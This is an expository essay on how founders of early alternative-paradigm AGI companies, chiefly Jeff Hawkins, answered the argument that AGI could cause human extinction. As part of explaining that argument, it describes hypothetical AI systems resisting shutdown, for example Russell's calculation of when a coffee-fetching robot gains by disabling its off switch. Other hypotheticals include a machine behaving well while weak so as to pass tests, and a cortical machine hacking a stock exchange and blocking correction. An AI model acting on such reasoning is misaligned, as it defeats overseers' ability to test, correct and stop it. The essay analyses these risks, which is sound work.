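# How founders of early alternative-paradigm AGI companies viewed catastrophic risk from AI

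## The companies, their founders and the risk argument they answered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Most developers now pursue it with deep neural networks, which are layered networks of simple computing units that learn from data. They improve these networks largely by scaling them up, which means adding units, data and computing power. Between 2001 and 2017, the founders of a handful of small companies mostly pursued alternative paradigms, research programmes for AGI that do not rely on scaling up standard deep neural networks. Jeff Hawkins of Numenta wanted to copy the workings of the neocortex, the sheet of brain tissue that models the world. Ben Goertzel, who started Novamente, worked on integrative AGI, which combines several kinds of learning, memory and reasoning in one architecture.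 Marek Rosa of GoodAI planned to train agents to learn skills gradually through a curriculum.

In the same years, a small group of writers argued that AGI could cause human extinction without anyone intending harm. The founders' responses ranged from dismissing the argument to rebutting it point by point to funding work on safety.

| Company | Founders | Founded | Route to AGI | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
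| Numenta | Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky, Dileep George | 2005 | Reverse-engineer the neocortex | Active, mainly in deep learning; its brain-based AGI work moved to a nonprofit in 2025 |
| Novamente, OpenCog, SingularityNET | Ben Goertzel and colleagues | 2001, 2008, 2017 | Many cognitive processes sharing one store of knowledge | SingularityNET is active |
| Vicarious | D. Scott Phoenix, Dileep George | 2010 | Software based on theorised principles of the brain | Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the business in 2022 |
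| GoodAI | Marek Rosa | 2014 | Agents that gradually accumulate skills | Active, with agents based on large language models |
| NNAISENSE | Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues | 2014 | Large neural networks aimed at general-purpose AI | The fund manager ACATIS bought it in 2025 |
| Geometric Intelligence | Gary Marcus, Zoubin Ghahramani and two others | 2014 | Machine learning informed by cognitive science | Uber bought it in 2016 |

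Goertzel's entry covers three organisations because they share one design. A company profile, Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), dates Novamente to 2001. OpenCog followed in 2008 as an open-source project built on Novamente's code. Its seed money came from Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), according to an essay by Goertzel on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). SIAI, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, helped fund OpenCog even though it was a critic of AGI projects and the main early proponent of the argument that AGI could destroy humanity. The 2017 date for SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services, is less well supported and comes from a cryptocurrency guide by Whatsertrade, *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?* *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes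 the latest version of Goertzel's design, in which separate cognitive processes work as agents on a shared store of knowledge, a network of nodes and links.

NNAISENSE and Geometric Intelligence fit the label "alternative paradigm" only loosely. The Swiss company directory startup.ch describes NNAISENSE as an outgrowth of IDSIA, an institute that had worked on neural networks since the early 1990s, and its products were neural networks for industry. NNAISENSE stood out for its ambition, which was to build the first practical general-purpose AI, according to CERN's speaker biography *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*. Geometric Intelligence promised to surpass deep learning, according to *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company* (Metz, 2016). But when Uber bought it, the company had reportedly published no research and sold no product (Marinova, 2016, *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've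 Never Heard Of*), so outsiders have little beyond its founders' descriptions to judge it by.

Few of these companies still follow their original approach. When Intrinsic bought the Vicarious business, Phoenix and most of the team joined Intrinsic, while George went to DeepMind with a smaller group. NNAISENSE now develops an investment model exclusively for its owner (ACATIS, 2025). GoodAI builds agents that add long-term memory to language models, and Numenta uses its neuroscience to improve deep learning. Hawkins still pursues the original aim through the Thousand Brains Project, the nonprofit that took over Numenta's brain-based work. Numenta named him the project's research adviser and a board member. He presented its goals for the coming year in a December 2025 video, *2026 and Beyond* (Thousand Brains Project, 2025).

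Goertzel and Hawkins started their companies before most of the writing on AI risk existed. Rosa, Schmidhuber and Marcus started theirs in 2014, the year the best-known book on the subject came out.

### The argument, step by step

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that also includes very large disasters that fall short of this. The argument that AGI poses either kind of risk has five steps, which several people contributed over half a century.

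The risk argument started with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

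Good's reasoning is about a machine's ability and does not cover what the machine would do with it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. His orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012 and developed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends; a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. His stock example is a machine that excels at all of this and whose only final goal is to make paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals, if any, a particular design would produce. Hawkins starts from this point when he replies that intelligence by itself brings no goals.

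Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that the content of a machine's goal matters less than one would think. He wrote the paper for the first conference on AGI, which Goertzel helped to organise. A machine built only to win at chess cannot win once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power. A system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running than if someone shuts it down, so one that always picks the action with the best chance of success will choose to stay on. Bostrom later used the name instrumental convergence for the idea that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Omohundro allowed that designers could counteract these tendencies if they set out to. His reasoning also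 applies only to systems that choose actions for the sake of some lasting goal, which a program that sorts photographs does not do.

The obvious remedy is to give the machine good goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SIAI, coined the term Friendly AI for AI designed so that its goals reliably stay good for humans. He spent much of the 2000s explaining why he thought it was so hard to build. Human values have many parts, and in his view losing one can ruin the rest. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he considered a machine that respected every human value except the dislike of monotony. It might create a future that consists of a single excellent experience, repeated for ever.

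Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, reached a similar worry from ordinary engineering. He pointed out in 2014 that a system maximising a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it can influence will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the outcome may be terrible even though the system did exactly what its makers specified. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he compared those makers to King Midas, who got what he asked for. This problem is called goal misalignment, meaning that a machine pursues a goal different from the one its makers or users intended. Russell proposes leaving machines uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask and to accept being switched off.

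Engineers usually deal with a badly chosen goal by noticing the damage and repairing the system. The final step of the argument is that they may not get the chance. A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability through self-improvement, too fast for people to intervene. Bostrom expressed the speed as a fraction:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

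Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but may become very slow if recalcitrance rises steeply because the easy gains come first. Nobody could measure recalcitrance when Bostrom wrote, and people who took AI risk seriously disagreed about takeoff more than about almost anything else. The economist Robin Hanson had argued at length for a slow takeoff in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Bostrom added that a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so good test results from early versions might be little evidence that later ones were safe.

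If all five steps hold, a catastrophe looks likely unless somebody solves the problem of goals first. Without a hard takeoff the argument is weaker but still has force, since misaligned machines could also gain influence over years as people came to depend on them more. Russell's version depends far less on takeoff speed than Yudkowsky's does. Publication dates also matter when judging the replies. Founders who spoke after 2014 could consult *Superintelligence*, which had not been published in 2010, when Goertzel complained that he could find no clear statement of the whole case and assembled one himself in order to answer it.

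### Four attitudes to the danger

People can be unworried about AGI for incompatible reasons. Some think that AGI is impossible, or so far off that its dangers don't concern anyone alive today. This is a forecast about technology, and it leaves open whether AGI would be safe once built. Russell replied that if astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would call it too early to start work on a defence. The strength of his comparison depends on how long a defence takes to prepare, and on whether useful preparation is possible before anyone knows what AGI will look like.

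Others expect AGI fairly soon but think it will be harmless. They accept Good's premise but reject a later step in the argument, usually by denying that an intelligent machine would have aims of its own to protect. Someone with this view can talk very confidently about building AGI and see no inconsistency in ignoring the risk argument.

A third attitude, which some critics misread as denial, is that AGI is dangerous but people should still build it. Those who hold this view usually argue that AGI's benefits outweigh the danger, that it would protect against other threats, or that somebody else will build it anyway. Goertzel accepts that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he thinks that holding back would be a grave mistake.

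The last group also accepts the danger, but concludes that safety work must come before development or at least proceed alongside it. SIAI's researchers held the stricter view. By Goertzel's account, in 2010 they did no practical work on AGI because they wanted a safe design before anyone started. A company that builds AGI while funding safety research holds the milder view, and from outside it can look much like a company that accepts the danger and continues anyway. The difference is whether concern about the danger changes what the company researches, what it publishes or how fast it develops AGI.

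A founder can hold more than one of these attitudes and may, for example, think AGI is distant but also very dangerous. Founders may also change their position as the technology develops.

### Accident, misuse and race

"Dangerous" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to accident or misuse. The five-step argument concerns accident, in which a machine does great harm that nobody intended. Goal misalignment is the main way this could happen. Misuse is harm that somebody intends, using a machine that works as its user wishes. It requires neither a hard takeoff nor a machine with goals of its own. Goertzel wrote in his essay that he worried much more about malicious people using early AGIs for massive destruction than about runaway self-improvement. Quoting only his doubts about accident would therefore understate how worried he was.

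An AI race is a competition to build AGI first, in which each party has reason to spend less on safety. It raises the odds of accidents, because developers skip tests, and of misuse, because they release systems before securing them. No single laboratory can solve the problem alone, because a developer with a sound safety method may still lose to a rival that skips it. GoodAI made the AI race the subject of a public competition round, "Solving the AI Race", in January 2018.

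Accident and misuse are different risks, so a rebuttal of one may not answer the other. Proof that intelligent machines have no drive to survive would rule out one cause of accidents but leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Keeping AGI in a single trusted laboratory might limit misuse but would not prevent a mistake inside that laboratory. Open publication enables more people to find faults and to do harm.

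### What counts as evidence of a founder's attitude

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has twice tried to chart such attitudes across the whole field. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated it with better methods and found about 72 projects. The institute cautions that a project's real attributes may differ from what the project publishes. A founder's real views may also differ from their public statements.

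Dated public statements are the most plentiful evidence. The date matters because a remark from 2005 about machines that barely worked is weak evidence of what the founder thought in 2023. The setting matters too, because founders talk to investors, recruits, journalists and regulators. They have a motive to play down danger because it frightens customers, and a motive to play it up because it makes the product sound powerful. They may privately believe something different from what they say, and outsiders usually can't check. A detailed argument is still more useful than a slogan because others can test it, whatever the founder's motives were.

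The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed it while their companies were building the most advanced AI systems in the world. Signing it therefore shows that a person takes the danger seriously, but not whether they would slow down because of it. The lack of a signature is weaker evidence of someone's views, because people decline to sign for many reasons, including dislike of the wording.

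Money and staff time are harder to fake, but their value as evidence depends on what they were used for. Rosa put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI when he founded it, which shows how much he wanted AGI but not how he viewed safety. A prize for ideas on avoiding an AI race is more relevant. Job titles can be very misleading. Goertzel was SIAI's Director of Research for a time, but by his own account the only research he directed there was OpenCog.

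## Jeff Hawkins of Numenta: intelligence as a map without motives

Jeff Hawkins co-founded the handheld computer companies Palm and Handspring and designed the PalmPilot, an early pocket organiser, before he opened a neuroscience institute in 2002 and started Numenta in 2005. He thinks AI will change this century at least as much as computers changed the last one, and he expects people to build machines far faster and more capable than themselves. He has also maintained since 2004 that these machines will not turn against humanity. His confidence comes from a theory of how the brain works and does not depend on AGI being far away.

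### The thousand-brains theory

The human neocortex, a sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick and the size of a large dinner napkin, makes up roughly 70 per cent of the brain's volume. Hawkins starts from a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that regions with very different jobs, such as vision and language, have remarkably similar circuits. Mountcastle suggested that they all run the same basic procedure and that the human neocortex grew large by repeating one unit many times. There is some evidence for this, since in blind people the areas that normally handle sight often take on touch or hearing. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, a 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt remarked that most neuroscientists accept only a weaker form of the idea. Hawkins agreed that regions differ in detail but said that the shared design was the place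 to start.

The repeating unit is the cortical column. A column is about the size of a grain of rice and contains 50,000 to 100,000 neurons, and a human neocortex has around 150,000 columns. In the thousand-brains theory, every column learns models of complete objects. The usual view is that the first visual areas detect small features, which later areas assemble into objects. Although a column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina, that patch moves. A column can learn the shape of a cup from one fingertip if it combines each sensation with the place on the cup where the finger felt it.

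To do this, the column needs a way to represent location. Hawkins explained why in *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*, a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Before a finger touches a cup, the brain predicts what it will feel, and people notice immediately when the prediction is wrong. The rim feels different from the base, so the brain can predict correctly only if it knows where the fingertip is relative to the cup. It therefore needs a reference frame, which works like the x, y and z axes an architect's software uses to position a door. Older parts of the brain already use such frames to track where an animal is in a room. Hawkins inferred that every column has a version of this mechanism, and that people also use it to organise abstract subjects such as mathematics and politics. He considers the evidence very clear, although he says he and his colleagues first deduced that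 the frames must exist and then looked for how neurons could produce them.

Many columns model the same cup, some through touch and others through sight. One column may sense a smooth curve, which could belong to a cup, a bottle or a ball. Another may sense a handle, which could belong to a cup or a suitcase. Long-range connections let the columns compare these possibilities and settle on the cup, the one object that fits both. Hawkins calls this voting and thinks people are conscious only of the result, which would explain why they perceive one cup even though the brain holds thousands of models of it.

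The theory matters to the risk argument mainly because Hawkins gives the column machinery for learning and predicting but none for wanting anything. He attributes hunger, fear and aggression to the "old brain", his name for everything outside the neocortex. To show how the two work together, he imagines a conversation in which the old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex calmly describes two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the word "tiger" and rejects the second route.

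Many neuroscientists dislike this division. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen reject the idea that evolution laid a new brain on top of an unchanged old one. Their criticism weakens Hawkins's evolutionary account more than his view of AI, which requires only that engineers can separate learning from motivation in a machine.

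### The view before 2021

Hawkins first applied the division to AI risk in *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. Some people feared that intelligent machines would resent serving humans or try to conquer the world, as intelligent humans have done. Hawkins thought they were confusing the neocortex's learning procedure with the emotional drives of the old brain. He argued that a machine that ran only the learning procedure would have no ambition or desire for wealth or status. Bostrom had already published his paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), but Hawkins was replying to an older fear, familiar from films. He gave much the same reply after Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments became widely known.

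In December 2014, the year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published, Hawkins spoke at a Silicon Valley event on intelligent machines. According to a press summary that Jurvetson reproduced in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, he told the audience that AI is not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is. He also predicted that researchers would finish reverse-engineering the neocortex in less than five years. They did not, and in 2021 he still hoped to build the technology within a few years. In 2025 his colleague Viviane Clay said that their software could not yet model how objects behave. The missed forecast is a reason for caution about his claim to know how a finished machine would act, though it does not refute his view of the danger.

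He answered the newer argument more directly in March 2015, in *The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us*, an essay for the technology site Re/code. He rejected three assumptions: that intelligent machines would replicate themselves, that they would have humanlike desires, and that machines smarter than people would set off an intelligence explosion. He argued against the explosion on the grounds that intelligence comes from learning. A machine with a faster and larger brain would still have to acquire its knowledge, and much of that requires observation and experiments in the physical world, which more computing power cannot speed up very much.

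This is a serious argument against the most extreme versions of a hard takeoff. It is weaker if the machine starts with most of what humans have already written down, or makes its gains in programming and mathematics, where experiments run on a computer. Hawkins limited his reassurance to the coming decades. He also thought people could easily change direction if a new threat appeared, but someone who expects a hard takeoff would deny this.

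In the 2016 Recode Decode episode *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta*, Hawkins and Dubinsky explained why people should not fear a machine takeover. The interviewer, Kara Swisher, suggested that the events of that year gave little sign that the human brain was improving. According to Numenta's *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast*, Hawkins responded by asking how humanity could embrace more of the new brain and shed more of the old, which suggests that he saw the old brain as the real danger.

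### The argument in *A Thousand Brains*

Hawkins gives the fullest statement of the case in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which has four chapters on machine intelligence, the last of them about existential risk. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and holds that a more sophisticated model means greater intelligence. On this basis he denies that today's AI systems are intelligent at all, and titles one chapter "Why There Is No 'I' in AI".

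Some of the disagreement between Hawkins and Bostrom comes from their different definitions of intelligence. Bostrom's includes choosing means to ends, so a system that is intelligent in his sense already selects actions, whereas one that is intelligent in Hawkins's sense might only answer questions. No experiment could refute either definition, but a definition can leave out the thing people are worried about.

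In his best-known comparison, Hawkins likens a model of the world to a map. A map can help a trader find a market or an army find a town to burn, but it has no goals of its own. He told Fridman that even a conscious machine could be indifferent to being switched off, because the desire to live comes from evolution, not understanding. His example of an evolved drive is the hummingbird in his garden, which cares for its young without being clever.

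Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since it is close to his orthogonality thesis. Hawkins is reassured that intelligence does not by itself give a machine bad goals, but Bostrom worries that it does not prevent them either. They disagree about what happens when somebody gives the machine a goal.

In Hawkins's view, intelligence is like a map and would have no motive unless somebody added one. A map has no motives almost by definition, but whether engineers can build a useful learner that resembles a map is an empirical question, and Hawkins's own theory makes it harder. Unlike a paper map, a cortical column learns by moving a sensor around, so something has to determine where the sensor goes next. Hawkins told Rutt that every column, as far as anyone knows, has an output that produces movement.

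In a 2015 message to Numenta's mailing list, *Response to Jeff Hawkins interview*, Dillon Bender wrote that a cortex on its own "knows virtually nothing and can cause nothing". He thought it would need some equivalent of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, but saw no reason why the result should behave like a human. Hawkins agrees that the learning system is inert by itself. He told Fridman that builders must give it a real or virtual body, goals and some sense of what to avoid.

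Hawkins's next premise is that harmful drives come from the old brain and that builders can leave them out. This empirical claim is easy to accept for hunger, jealousy and rage. But a machine without these drives could still have a goal, and Hawkins wants it to have one. He imagines sending robots to Mars to prepare a settlement and points out that nobody would want to find them lying in the sun all day.

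Hawkins expects engineers to build in safeguards together with the goals. His example is his own car, which follows his instructions until it detects an obstacle and then brakes against his wishes. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey people unless obeying would injure someone. He is predicting both that engineers will add such safeguards and that they will do it well. An automatic brake has a narrow job and the car has no plan for it to obstruct, but a robot with a long task and a detailed understanding of its own parts might have a plan that a safeguard would obstruct. Hawkins does not explain how to specify goals that would prevent this, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes centres his critique on that omission.

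Hawkins also doubts that any machine could be superhuman in general. A reader's notes on the book, also titled *A Thousand Brains*, give two of his reasons: people can do too many things for one machine to beat them at all of them, and knowledge of the world keeps changing. The reader objects that a machine could learn much faster than people in general without learning rare languages or trivial skills. This objection is decisive for the risk argument, because a dangerous machine would need to outdo people only at the tasks that help it achieve its goals, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

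### The off switch

Near the end of his argument, Hawkins turns to goal misalignment and describes it fairly, including the machine's efforts to prevent anyone from stopping it. He replies that this scenario "depends on two improbabilities". The machine would have to accept one request and then ignore later ones, and Hawkins asks why anyone would design it that way. It would also have to command enough resources to defeat all human efforts to stop it.

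Stuart Russell answers that nobody would have to design it. He applies the reasoning of Omohundro's chess example to a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability *p* if nobody interferes, there is a probability *q* that somebody will switch it off before it finishes, and disabling the switch would take some effort and lower its chance of success by *c*.

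chance of success if it leaves the switch alone = *p*(1 − *q*)

chance of success if it disables the switch = *p* − *c*

The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever *pq* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, disabling the switch is worthwhile as long as doing so lowers the robot's chance of fetching the coffee by less than nine percentage points. The calculation doesn't depend on fear of death or anything else from the old brain. It does assume that the robot knows about the switch, foresees that someone may use it, can prevent that, and has no goal other than fetching coffee. Russell's conclusion therefore applies to capable planners with fixed objectives, not to every machine with a task.

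Hawkins discussed Russell's *Human Compatible* with his colleagues in August 2020, at a research meeting that Numenta recorded and published. He understood Russell to mean that a machine with an objective will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it, and he found this hard to believe. He said that humans don't behave like that. He might pursue something aggressively, but if someone asked him to stop, he would agree. He could not see why a machine that accepted one objective would ignore a later one.

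His summary overstated Russell's claim, because Russell's proposal for a machine uncertain about what people want aims to prevent this resistance. Hawkins also missed that a machine would use its old objective to judge a proposed change, even though it would follow the new objective once it had one. Similarly, most parents would refuse a pill that ended their love for their children, even though they would not miss the love after taking it.

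People usually stop when asked because they have many goals, including staying on good terms with others. This suggests that a mind with a suitable mixture of goals can be both intelligent and correctable, but it does not show that a machine would get that mixture without careful design.

At the meeting, Hawkins's colleague Subutai Ahmad raised the opposite worry, that a machine which obeyed anyone who spoke to it would be very dangerous. Another colleague suggested that the machine should propose each action and wait for approval. Ahmad's worry makes the first thing Hawkins considered improbable seem more likely. If a safe machine must refuse some people, then ignoring certain requests is part of its normal operation, and its designers have to get the exceptions right. Hawkins told Fridman that intelligent machines will sometimes ignore commands, as his car does, but not to serve purposes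 of their own.

Hawkins argues that a machine could resist all human efforts only if it controlled most of the world's communications, production and transport. It might instead use blackmail if someone had put it in charge of nuclear weapons. He says societies already guard against the same threat from humans by requiring more than one person to launch a nuclear missile. These are empirical claims about how hard it is to take over the world, and he is surely right that it would be hard for any machine available in 2021.

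But the two unlikely events are linked, which makes their improbability less reassuring. If they were independent and each had a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both would be one in ten thousand. Omohundro argues, however, that a machine that resists shutdown to protect its goal has the same reason to acquire resources. If machines that resisted shutdown usually succeeded in acquiring resources too, the chance of both would be much closer to one in a hundred. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. A machine might also need far less than control of world transport, since a copy of itself on another computer might be enough to survive an attempt to switch it off.

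### What Hawkins fears

Hawkins fears self-replication most. He told Fridman that he was "scared as hell" of it and that intelligence is "not risky at all." His main example is an engineered virus, which has no intelligence but could kill enormous numbers of people. Anything that copies itself can spread without further help from its makers. It can also evolve, and evolution gave living things their drive to survive. He urged people never to create a self-replicating machine.

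Hawkins was less worried that this would happen by accident. A physical machine that replicated itself would need to find raw materials, obtain energy and build new factories without human involvement, and he did not expect anyone to build one in the next hundred years. Fridman objected that companies would find self-reproducing products very tempting. Hawkins replied that governments should regulate such products, as they do other profitable but harmful things, and that intelligent machines would help people understand and reduce the risks.

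The hundred-year estimate applies to factories. Software can copy itself without one, and Hawkins said that replication would be dangerous in the virtual world too. He thinks a machine would replicate only if somebody built it to. But if Omohundro is right, a machine with a long-term goal and access to other computers would have a reason to replicate even if nobody intended it to, so the danger Hawkins ranks highest could follow from the one he dismisses.

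In the same conversation, Hawkins also called AI a dangerous technology, perhaps an especially dangerous one, and said he was "totally worried" about people who apply it badly. He disagreed with others only about whether the AI itself would create an existential risk, so quoting just his dismissal of that risk would make him sound much less worried than he is.

Hawkins worries most about people. In *A Thousand Brains*, the chapter on the existential risks of human intelligence is longer than the one on machine intelligence, and it follows a chapter called "False Beliefs". According to the thousand-brains theory, such beliefs can arise because people learn much of what they know through language and cannot check it by moving around and touching things, so a brain can hold a model that is consistent but wrong. Hawkins thinks false beliefs last when people cannot test them directly, ignore evidence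 against them and pass them on to others. They become an existential risk when people who hold them also have nuclear weapons and the short-sighted drives of the old brain.

Hawkins told Rutt that he cares most about humanity's knowledge and its ability to understand the world, and much less about its genes. He hopes that intelligent machines will carry this knowledge forward after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Someone with these values may be less alarmed than most people by a future in which machines outlast humans. But Hawkins does not use these values to argue against AI risk, and his other arguments do not depend on them.

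### The exchanges with Sam Harris and Lex Fridman

The writer and podcaster Sam Harris had been warning about AI for years when he interviewed Hawkins in *The Future of Intelligence* (2021). In a 2016 TED talk, he had imagined a machine that thought a million times faster than its builders and did 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the conversation with Hawkins, Harris similarly objected that machines would think so much faster than people that even their owners would not understand what was going on inside them. He argued that a system that complex could accidentally cause disaster in countless ways, however careful its builders were.

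Hawkins granted that AI carried risk but denied that the risk was existential. He said that people who feared extinction did not understand what intelligence is, and that they were projecting the way humans have treated animals and other humans onto something more like a smart computer. He said engineers could put bad things into a computer, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that".

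This addresses the fear of a cruel or domineering machine, but Harris's objection doesn't require one, because a fast and opaque system could do great damage while pursuing a goal its makers thought harmless. The blogger argued that even if Hawkins knows nobody who would build a malicious machine, norms of good conduct can collapse. The blogger did not want human survival to depend on them. In the same conversation, Hawkins said he thought about the danger a lot and did not want to do something stupid.

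Hawkins returned to the debate soon afterwards when he spoke to Fridman. He thought Harris's use of the word "intuition" showed the real difference between them, which was that Harris was guessing about an unknown machine while Hawkins was describing something he understood and was building. He said a computer can run any software but can never give itself another register (a small storage unit in the processor). In his view, a machine modelled on the neocortex would likewise be unable to give itself new goals.

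Fridman answered with the example of social media recommendation algorithms. Their engineers understood how they worked, but not how they would affect society once millions of people used them. Hawkins agreed that nobody can predict all the uses of a general technology, and gave computer viruses as an example. But he distinguished unforeseen uses from things a machine cannot do unless someone deliberately makes them possible.

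That distinction is sound, but the register example does not show which side of it goal misalignment falls on. An engineer can predict very little about what software will do from the limits of the processor it runs on. A neocortical machine would also learn almost everything it knew, so an engineer could understand every detail of a column and still not know what plans the machine would form after years of experience. Hawkins's understanding of the mechanism gives him good reason to think the machine would lack anger and hunger, but much weaker grounds for predicting how it would pursue a goal he gave it.

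### After ChatGPT

Hawkins did not change his position after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, even though a capable and widely used AI had arrived by a route he had rejected. In an interview with Sima, in *AI will not destroy humanity*, he said that chatbots learn only the statistics of text and will remain limited until they can move about and interact with the world. He named misinformation and warfare as likely harms of AI, but said he saw no direct existential risk and referred readers to his book for the reasons.

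Those reasons do not apply well to language models. In the book he argues about a machine that copies the neocortex and leaves out the old brain. A language model copies neither, and engineers train it on text by people who have the old brain's drives. Hawkins could answer that a language model is not intelligent enough to be dangerous, but by "intelligent" he means that a system learns a model of the world by interacting with it. A system that does not learn this way might still write software, persuade people and carry out long tasks, and whether it could cause a catastrophe depends on what it can do. His interview also shows that the question had practical importance for Numenta, which had developed technology to make language models much cheaper to run.

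He repeated the map argument to Rutt in 2025. By then the Thousand Brains Project had working software, and he said the technology itself posed no risk. He said it was nonsense to think it might run away and take over the world, and that Bostrom had gone off the deep end. In his view, the risks come from how people apply AI.

Hawkins gave more weight to the choice of goals than in some earlier statements. He told Rutt that someone has to assign tasks to the system and that "we" have to be careful about that part. He described this as a responsibility for his own team and for everyone who uses the technology. Anyone could join the second group, because the project had published its code in November 2024 under a licence that, as Clay explained in the same conversation, lets anyone use it for any purpose.

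## Where goals would come from in a machine modelled on the neocortex

Hawkins accepts that people must be careful about the tasks they give a cortical machine. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks care will not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to give such a machine a goal and be sure it will pursue what its makers meant. Byrnes is an unusual critic because he agrees with Hawkins that the neocortex runs one general learning procedure, that engineers could copy it, and that intelligence and goals are separate. Hawkins's work first interested him in the idea that neuroscience could lead to AGI, and that interest grew into a job. He still thinks a machine built this way could cause human extinction by accident, so their disagreement about risk cannot come only from different theories of the brain.

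Byrnes redraws the line between the new brain and the old one. He separates the parts that learn from scratch during an animal's life, which include the neocortex and several older structures, from the parts that evolution wired in advance, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the drives. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a summary of changes to his series, he argues that the wired-in parts supply the admirable drives as well as the ugly ones. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability, and he expects the same of humans. Many evolutionary psychologists would reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. But if he is right about the drives, an engineer who left out the old brain to avoid rage and jealousy would also leave out compassion.

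### The Judge

Byrnes turns Hawkins's imagined conversation about food and tigers into a two-part design. A learning system modelled on the neocortex suggests plans, and a second part, which he calls the Judge, marks each plan as good or bad. Hawkins wants robots that will prepare a settlement on Mars, so their Judge must favour plans that lead to a settlement, and Byrnes asks what code would make it do that.

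Byrnes assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple, hand-written program with no understanding of Mars or settlements. He assumes this because a Judge that understood such things would need its own motivation to judge plans properly, which would bring back the original problem. He is open to using a trained neural network instead, but says he does not know what examples would train it properly.

A simple Judge has trouble with tasks that take several steps. Suppose the settlement needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that the robot lacks. The robot has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to favor the promising ideas even though it has no concept of a lubricant.

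Byrnes's solution works backwards from the goal. The Judge begins with a rule that marks the settlement as good. When the learner generates a plan in which an oxygen machine makes the settlement possible, the Judge marks the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as probably good too. A later plan connects the gear to the oxygen machine, and another connects the lubricant to the gear. The Judge ends up with a long list of values for patterns but no information about what they mean. Byrnes thinks that the human brain does something like this, partly in the basal ganglia, and that a capable machine of this type would have to do it too.

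### A wrong rule, or values that drift from it

Outer misalignment means that the Judge's rule does not express what people want. Byrnes imagines that somebody puts a cortical machine in charge of a company. Shareholders sue, and lawyers pressure the owner into setting the Judge to reward only a higher share price. The machine makes sound business decisions for a year or two while it keeps learning. Eventually it works out how to break into the stock exchange and set the price to infinity, and its steps to prevent anyone from changing the price back include causing a pandemic and hunting down the survivors.

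Byrnes's general point does not depend on the lurid ending or the obviously foolish goal, both of which he expects readers to object to. Because the Judge does not understand the world, any rule its designers write will only approximate what they want. A weak machine that pursues this approximation may do roughly the right thing, but a more capable one can find the cases where it fails.

Inner misalignment can occur even if the rule is right. The stored values reflect what seemed good when the Judge added them to its list, but the rule may favour something different if the Judge could see the results. For example, a robot that had spent years valuing lubricant might keep hoarding it after the settlement had plenty.

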